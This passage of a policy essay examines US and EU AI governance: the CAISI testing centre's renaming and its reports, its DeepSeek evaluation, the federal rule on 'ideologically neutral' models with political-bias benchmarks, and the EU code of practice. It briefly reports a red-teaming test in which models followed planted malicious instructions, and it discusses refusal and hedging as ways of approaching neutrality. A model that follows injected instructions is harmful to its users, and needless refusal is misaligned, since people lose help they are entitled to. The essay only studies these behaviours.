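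People disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic". Both have a point, because the centre kept testing the same kinds of dangerous capability but now also had a duty to promote the industry it tested. Lutnick promised that the centre would not regulate, but its predecessor had not regulated either.

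On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on terminology. It describes current systems as representing "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", as quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, largely repeat the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, so the centre's new name presupposes a level of capability that its staff might be expected to test for.

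### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known publication, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

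In one security test, testers planted malicious instructions intended to divert a model from the user's task. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Country of origin doesn't affect the scoring, which depends only on whether the model followed the planted instructions.

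The testers also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, iHLS reported. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers echoing the Chinese Communist Party's account as the American models did. A buyer can't tell from that ratio alone how common such answers are. For example, counts of 8 for DeepSeek and 2 for the American models would mean rates of about 4% and 1%, while counts of 160 and 40 would mean 84% and 21%.

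The test's baseline is defensible because it counts only wrong or misleading answers, not every answer that Beijing would like. A model that denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is wrong. Deciding what is misleading about Taiwan's legal status takes more judgement, because governments disagree about it. The questions covered only China, the subject on which DeepSeek's models were most likely to repeat Chinese official claims. Questions about subjects on which American officials have misled the public might have produced a different ranking, so the result does not show that American models are more truthful in general.

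CAISI had authority to run the test under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed it to check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" (quoted in Khanna, 2026). A standards body is also a sensible place to develop ways to measure state influence on a model. But a standard normally applies to anything tested against it, and this one named a single country. The report described the Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI could have kept the same questions, added others about the claims of several governments, including its own, and asked every model all of them.

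### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reported that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* reported instead that he was still in the hiring process when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall, a former government science official. The department praised Fall's "scientific leadership" in a statement quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

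Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the administration had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Officials may have had a neutral reason to drop Burns, since a director should not judge the models of a company he has just left. But that concern would apply equally to a recruit from any other developer, and CAISI could have met it by keeping him out of Anthropic's evaluations. If officials dropped him because his old employer had defied the Pentagon, they used a scientific appointment to settle a political quarrel. Without a public reason, outsiders can't tell whether the motive was neutral or political.

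Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). An official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had still not done so in early November.

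### What happened to the reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The order assigned this work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue testing internally.

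Officials worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. That is a serious reason to withhold some details, because a full account of what a model can break into would help an attacker choose targets, but it is a weaker reason to withhold every result. An institute can publish how a model performed without explaining how to repeat the attack, or wait to publish until the company has fixed the problem.

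Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and said it had become a trusted resource for developers (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, defended a political test that the Trump administration had ordered, asking Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

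The centre has published some work since the reported order, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported order. In July CAISI and the British institute published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST has also issued guidance, under the centre's latest name, on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

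The evidence better supports a narrower complaint. The only individual models with 2026 assessments on NIST's lists are DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all of which are Chinese. In 2024, the British and American institutes published joint tests of models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

Suppose the centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds a serious flaw in four of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. Every report is accurate, but readers learn of serious flaws in four Chinese models and no American ones. Selective enforcement in broadcasting creates a similar bias. There may be an innocent explanation here, since anyone can download these Chinese models, while American companies often give the centre confidential access to theirs before release. But the 2024 reports show that confidentiality does not always prevent publication.

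### Reporting to the White House

The centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The claim rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The AP said they knew about continuing conversations, although they had left the government. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The report is credible enough to take seriously, but it does not establish what the staff have to report or whether anyone has tried to change a finding.

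Some people think closeness to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even an independent tester has little influence if nobody consults it, and the centre's role inside the government has been shrinking. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the White House did not list CAISI among the agencies participating in "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse it set up to coordinate security reviews and manage access to some advanced models.

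An informal arrangement leaves little for anyone to inspect. The centre already answers to the president through the commerce secretary, whom Congress can summon. If a White House aide telephones a tester and asks for a softer conclusion, the published report will look like any other. According to Wyden (2026), the Commerce Department also weakened the rules against such requests in August by removing explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Ron Wyden opposes the administration and wrote to the department mainly about the census, but it also oversees NIST.

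### Who may test American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, explaining that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British.

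This was a request, but the companies had reason to treat it as more than that. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on new Anthropic models for about two weeks. The stated aim is reasonable, but a review without a deadline can work as a veto. If a company plans to release a model in four weeks and the American review takes five, the British testers won't see the model before the public does.

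The administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that his government would keep its early access. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

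British testers can reach their conclusions without the US government's permission, but they need access to the models. That access matters to Americans too, because when two institutes that answer to different governments test the same model, a large disagreement would give outsiders reason to suspect that one of them had made a mistake or come under pressure.

### Redirection and the tests themselves

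Elected governments are entitled to decide what their scientists study. Whether they redirected these institutes legitimately depends largely on whether they acted openly and gave reasons that opponents could contest:

| Change | Did the government announce it? | Did it give a public reason? | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| British remit, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Which risks to study |
| American remit, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Which risks to study, and promotion of US industry |
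| Loss of Burns, April 2026 | Only the choice of Fall | Not for dropping Burns | Who leads |
| Pause in reports, June 2026 | No, the press reported it | Only through unnamed sources | What the public can learn |
| Limit on British access, September 2026 | No, the press reported it | Only through an unnamed official | Who else can test |
| Informal reporting, autumn 2026 | No, and it rests on two unnamed sources | No | Who can influence the staff |

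Both changes of remit look legitimate, even to someone who gives bias more weight than Kyle did. A later minister could restore bias to the remit. The 2026 decisions are harder to defend because officials mostly avoided explaining them.

None of this shows that the tests have become biased. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, but did not identify any altered findings. Even if the British institute has dropped bias from its priorities, it may still measure hacking ability as impartially as before.

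A tester could favour one side without falsifying anything. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. Testers who allow one attempt have a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, but with ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Either test can be reasonable, depending on whether a real attacker could keep trying. But if the testers gave Chinese models ten attempts and American models one, equally capable models could look very different. The best protection is to fix the number of attempts before testing, use it for every model and publish it with the results.

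### The five questions

The British institute is meant to be neutral between the companies that lend it models. The American centre is meant to be neutral between American developers but not between countries, since its remit openly favours American technology. Neither institute gives much say to people whom AI harms in ways outside its list of risks.

The founding documents left governments free to decide which risks counted, who would lead the testing and what to publish. Ministers and presidential appointees made these decisions. Companies decided whether to hand over their models, though pressure from the White House also influenced them.

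American developers gained some privacy about their models' weaknesses, while national security officials gained control over testing and publication. Calling this capture would require evidence that the companies caused it, but OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI just before the reported order to stop publishing. Chinese developers may also have gained a little if the centre no longer reports how often their models repeat propaganda.

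Congress could establish the centre in law and give its director a fixed term, but the term would offer limited protection now that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies more easily. A duty to publish would probably help more. The law could require the centre to list every model it tests and release the results within, say, 90 days, with a written reason for anything it withholds. Outsiders could then see whether it withheld results for American models more often than for Chinese ones.

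Britain's main weakness is its access to models. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a frontier model in the country. Companies might respond by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere, and the White House could still tell them not to share their models with British testers.

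## The US rule that government AI models be ideologically neutral

In July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 told federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Officials then spent more than a year turning this into contract terms. By October 2026, the clause for purchases through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, no longer required neutrality but still let officials test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

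### Two principles and three incidents

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

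The ban covers only intentional judgments, so a developer whose model leans left or right by accident would not violate it. The exception for visible judgments also allows quite a lot. For example, a vendor might publish a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything) that tells the model to favour trade unions. The vendor has a defence because users can see the judgment, but officials could still say that the model is not a neutral tool.

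The order cites three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no companies, but the first incident matches Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and admitted the feature had gone wrong.

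Under the order, DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent race and sex, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A model that suppresses facts is inaccurate whatever its politics, but unconscious bias and systemic racism are subjects of academic research as well as political causes. The order leaves unclear whether a model may explain such ideas, rely on them or endorse them.

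No conservative idea appears on the order's list. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, an instruction the company then withdrew. The order doesn't mention this recent and well-known case of a developer's instructions affecting a model's politics. If the rule had to read the same after the two sides' names were swapped, it would need at least one example from each side.

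### What vendors have to hand over

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they buy an LLM:

- the developer's acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
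- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask what training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. It should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt.

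OMB dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle, and it did not define a dogma or set a passing score. Large developers already publish most of the basic documents, so a vendor could meet the minimum request without anyone learning how its model answers a question about abortion. Zalnieriute makes a similar complaint about audits that only check paperwork. But a demand for documents also gives officials less discretion to punish a vendor for opinions they dislike.

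### The contract clause

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, went much further. It restored DEI as the example of a dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. The government could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, unsolicited ideological content or any other factor it chose, and would not have to disclose the questions or the method. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor did not follow the principles, the vendor would pay the reasonable costs of removing the model.

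Two other provisions made neutrality harder to define. When the government asked, contractors had to carry out new OMB directives on AI during the contract, as far as possible. A model also could not refuse a request because of its developer's discretionary policies. A company whose model declined to recommend a candidate might have breached that provision, although declining is one of the simplest ways to stay neutral.

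After industry protests, GSA published a softer draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) found that neutrality was the one area where the draft had become stricter, because contractors now had to "ensure" compliance. GSA removed the reference to DEI but listed ways ideology might enter a model, such as through the choice of training data. Officials would have to reveal their benchmarks only if they used the results against a contractor. The draft also required agencies to give a contractor specific written notice and a chance to fix the problem before they could end the contract and charge removal costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

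Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections to the GSA's revised draft AI clause, and the disputed provisions included the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The law firm Alston & Bird reported the complaint that the provisions lacked objective standards.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. It replaced the two principles with a single duty to use reasonable efforts to make a model accurate and objective, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the clause also dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The government kept its right to run tests, and it may now suspend a model "at any time" instead of only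 until the vendor fixes a problem. The clause limits a contractor's liability for removal costs to 25% of the affected order's value.

| Document | Example of a dogma | What the vendor must do | Government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | DEI | Follow both principles under new contract terms | Not mentioned |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | None | Supply documents and follow both principles | Not required |
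| GSA draft, March 2026 | DEI | Make commercial efforts to follow both principles | Own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | None | Ensure that the model follows both principles | Own benchmarks, disclosed if used against the vendor |
| GSA final clause, September 2026 | None | Make reasonable efforts on accuracy and objectivity | Still allowed, including for ideological content |

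GSA therefore dropped most of the neutrality standard and kept the test. An official who dislikes a model's answers can suspend it without arguing that the answers broke a rule, so the vendor has less to dispute. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

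Other agencies can write their own terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, includes a clause barring models that by default systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must check compliance every year unless the department sets another schedule, and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix a failure. The clause does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

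This definition is more even-handed than the order's because it names no side, and it concerns what a model does instead of what its developer intended. But it protects every viewpoint, including false ones. A model that tells a user that vaccines do not cause autism disfavours the view that they do, and the truth-seeking principle requires that answer. The clause is also unclear about who writes the tests, because "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" could mean either the contractor or the government.

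### The NIST framework

Trump published his AI Action Plan on the day he signed the order. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

NIST's original framework, from January 2023, asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. It also asks them to assess AI's environmental impact, which is a wider subject than climate change. NIST covers false information most fully in a 2024 companion guide on generative AI.

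NIST had apparently not replaced the framework by mid-2026. Crowell & Moring reported that GSA's June draft still based its definitions of suppliers' roles on version 1.0. Because of the delay, GSA's March draft would have required vendors to supply documents consistent with both the NIST framework, which recommended DEI, and the Unbiased AI Principles, which called DEI a dogma.

NIST moved faster in changing its instructions to outside scientists. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions for those working with the testing institute no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness, and asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias. If NIST does edit the framework, an organisation that follows it may never test whether its model spreads false stories about an election, whichever party they help.

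### Did the models already lean one way?

The administration presents the rule as a correction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes it as protection against AI answers that ideologies such as DEI have distorted and made less accurate. On this view, earlier policy was not neutral. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to advance equity, and the NIST framework endorsed DEI by name.

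There is also decent evidence that the models lean left. Fisher, Appel and colleagues, who do not support the order, accept in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that most current models have a liberal bias. In another 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents, Democrats as well as Republicans, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The Democrats' judgment is more persuasive because partisans rarely see bias in their own favour.

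As a customer, the government also has to choose some model, and few people would object if it refused to buy one that invents facts. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

Critics can accept most of this and still object to the rule's wording. If nobody defines an ideological dogma, the people in office decide what counts as one. If the next president kept the order but replaced "DEI" with "climate denial" or "Christian nationalism", a vendor could fall out of compliance overnight without changing its model. The Federal Communications Commission's rules on balance in broadcasting were open to similar use by both parties.

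The effect may also reach beyond the government, because training a frontier model is expensive and a company may prefer to change the one it sells to everybody rather than train a separate one for the government. The order reduces this risk by letting vendors disclose a judgment instead of removing it, and a vendor can also write a separate system prompt for federal users. But a company that doesn't know which questions officials will ask has a reason to make its model cautious about all of them. The danger is that an official could punish a vendor for its model's politics and outsiders would find it hard to tell, though none of this shows that an official has done so.

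### How researchers measure political neutrality

The easiest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a questionnaire, such as the Political Compass test, and plot its answers. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models often answer differently when they can reply in their own words instead of picking an option. Few users ask a chatbot whether it strongly agrees or disagrees with a political statement, so a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use.

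Paired prompts are closer to ordinary use. A tester asks for an essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better, then one on why the Republicans' is better. If the model writes three careful paragraphs for one party and one hedged paragraph for the other, the tester can tell that it treated them unequally without deciding which policy is right.

Anthropic used this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. An AI grader judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. The even-handedness scores were:

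| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the main grader, which is a good reason for caution, though two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's. It published the prompts, so critics can rerun the test with a different grader.

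For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and inflaming the user's views. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that charged liberal questions produced more bias in its models than charged conservative ones did.

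OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. That figure covers every answer, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political answer in ten was biased. The share of political answers that are biased would be a more useful measure. Both companies have since released new models, so these results are better evidence about the methods than about the chatbots people use now.

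Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a practical definition of neutrality that he calls "maximum equal approval". An answer is neutral if people on each side of an issue approve of it at the same rate and that rate is as high as possible. Suppose 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approve of one answer, 60% of each approve of a second, and 30% of each approve of a third. The 60% answer is the most neutral. The definition is less clear if 70% of one side and 65% of the other approve of another answer, because someone must then decide whether the higher approval is worth the five-point gap.

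### Eight ways to come close

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be completely neutral. Their philosophical reasons resemble the sceptic's case against neutral procedures. They argue that neutrality already favours values such as tolerance, that a moderate position is still a position, and that saying nothing tends to help the stronger side. They add that nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the effects of an answer. Their technical reasons are that models learn from text and ratings produced by people with political views, and that answers vary at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a biased answer.

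These arguments are strongest against a claim of perfect neutrality in every sense. The lack of a neutral midpoint, for example, doesn't stop a model from giving equal help to people on both sides of it. The paper concedes that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. It then adopts Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees, and describes eight ways to approximate it:

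| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | A fact about current school spending can look like support for it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
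| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | People may still be swayed by it |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats users and comparable topics alike | Answers don't fit individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known leanings | The leanings remain |
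| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different leanings | Unsafe or misleading systems may spread too |

Some of these approaches conflict. If a model praises Trump and Obama equally warmly, it satisfies uniform neutrality, but each answer is still biased on its own. The executive order combines several approaches without ranking them. Letting vendors comply through disclosure is a form of system transparency, and the demand for a "neutral" tool suggests refusal or pluralism.

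The researchers also tested which approaches models used. They chose a desired response for each type of question and put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since replaced all four. GPT-4o came closest to the desired responses. It gave direct answers to 88.6% of 44 questions about voting, refused all 30 harmful questions and presented several views on 99.3% of the political opinion questions. Llama did not refuse 30% of the harmful questions, and R1 did not refuse 83%. R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8% of its answers to the opinion questions, and Llama in 8.1%.

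GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions and agreed with the grades 75% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers' choice of desired responses matters more. They wanted direct answers to 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and GPT-4o gave them 64.6% of the time. Claude presented several views on 68.8% of the questions, which the researchers counted as unnecessary hedging. The declaration includes rights to medical care and to join a trade union, and Americans disagree about what the government owes people in both areas. On those questions, the researchers wanted models to take a position that Claude avoided.

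### One question, two verdicts

Suppose someone asks a government chatbot whether voters should have to show photo identification. The model gives two points in favour, that the requirement deters impersonation and raises confidence in elections, and two against, that impersonation is very rare and that some eligible voters have no identification. The points are equally long, and the model draws no conclusion. This answer is neutral if neutrality means equal coverage.

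Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the requirement read the answer, and 75 opponents approve of it but only 45 supporters do. The supporters complain that "very rare" weakens their point about impersonation, while nothing weakens the opponents' points. Under Stray's definition, the answer isn't neutral.

The developer therefore adds a sentence about a study by Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, who found that strict identification laws had no significant effect on turnout in American elections from 2008 to 2018. Approval is now 64% among supporters and 62% among opponents:

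| Answer | Equal coverage | Equal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes, with two points for each side | Fails, 45% to 75% |
| Revised | Fails, with three points to two | Passes, 64% to 62% |

The developer can defend every sentence in both versions as accurate, so the truth-seeking principle doesn't settle the choice. An official could reject either answer by picking the other definition. This illustrates the critics' objection, which would apply equally to an official from either party.

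### The five questions

The order's wording is neutral between political parties, but its only example of a dogma comes from one side. The Energy Department's clause is neutral between all viewpoints but sacrifices some accuracy. In practice, neither treats all vendors alike, because companies that resell someone else's model depend on its developer for the documents. Vought acknowledged this difficulty when he told agencies to consider a vendor's place in the supply chain.

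The order did not define dogma, specify which questions have factual answers, or set out how to measure balance. OMB partly addressed this by asking for documents, while GSA and the Energy Department wrote different clauses. Under the GSA clause, whoever writes the government's benchmarks decides much of what remains open.

Contractors gained a weaker duty and a limit on their costs, partly by commenting on drafts. This fits the pattern of business influence on rulemaking, but it is poor evidence of capture, since the public also had little to gain from a vague standard. Officials gained a broader power to suspend models. It is less clear whether conservative users now get fairer answers from government chatbots. Finding out would require running the same test on the models agencies used before and after the order.

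A vendor that loses a contract can challenge the termination before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. Members of the public can't sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights. GSA's promised rulemaking is the best chance to repair the clause. The agency has a good reason to keep current test questions secret, since vendors could train their models to pass them, but it could publish each set after retiring it. It could also include a mirror-image version of every political question and give all vendors the same test. Outsiders could then check whether a model failed because it was biased or because its answers conflicted with the government's views.

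## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union had 13 outside experts draft its code for advanced AI and let hundreds of organisations take part from the start, whereas the US General Services Administration wrote its AI contract clause itself and then asked for comments. Campaigners complained that AI companies got special access to the European experts, and the companies complained that the experts went beyond the law.

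### Who could take part

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. All of these developers need a copyright policy, and most must document their models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so it requires the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, to arrange a code of practice. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The duties are the same for those that don't sign, but they must show compliance some other way. If the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules instead.

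The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different groups:

- AI developers had to operate in the EU or plan to.
- Other companies and industry associations also needed a legitimate interest in the code.
- Academics and independent experts had to show relevant expertise but could live anywhere.
- Civil society and rightsholders' organisations needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented the people they spoke for.

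Applications closed on 25 August 2024, less than four weeks after they opened. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online launch in September. According to the European Commission, the process involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops in total.

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who were unpaid and could have no financial interest in the result. They ran four working groups, which discussed each draft online. The chairs asked a "balanced set of stakeholders" to speak, and everyone else could answer polls, according to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Participants could also comment in writing, and had two weeks to do so for the first draft, from 19 December to 15 January for the second, and 19 days for the third.

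AI developers also met the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round, because the developers were the code's "main addressees". In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission promised that all participants would receive high-level minutes.

### The list of systemic risks

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't list these risks, so the chairs had to. Their list changed with each of the first three versions:

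| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers may add others, such as large-scale privacy infringements |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight | Developers must consider privacy, surveillance and illegal content |
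| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber-attacks; weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Discrimination joins the risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights and decide which are systemic |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains some of the chairs' thinking. Besides the Act's definition, they considered whether a harm could happen quickly, set off further harms or be irreversible, and whether a few people could do great damage. They also considered whether developers could test for the harm and whether international bodies had recognised it.

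The questions about speed and irreversibility suit sudden disasters better than discrimination, so choosing them was partly a substantive value judgment. But they can't explain why discrimination was removed from the list, because the chairs had kept it there in the same draft that set out those questions.

Another reason they gave, for the third draft, was that the optional risks, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. The best argument for this is that discrimination isn't specific to advanced models. A simple program that scores job applicants can discriminate too, and the employer who uses it is often better placed than the developer to notice.

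The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that existing laws leave a gap when the problem starts in the model. It cites research finding that larger language models understood African American English better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. A bias that grows as models become more capable comes closer to the Act's definition, and one biased model can pass its bias on to many products.

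The final code restored part of what the third draft had removed. Signatories have to consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination and privacy. But a developer can consider discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and go no further, which it can't do with biological weapons.

### The workshops and the lobbying papers

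*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews and leaked lobbying papers. It reports that 15 of the companies invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half, were from the US. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them. Officials normally took the top ten, though sources said they sometimes avoided controversial ones. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

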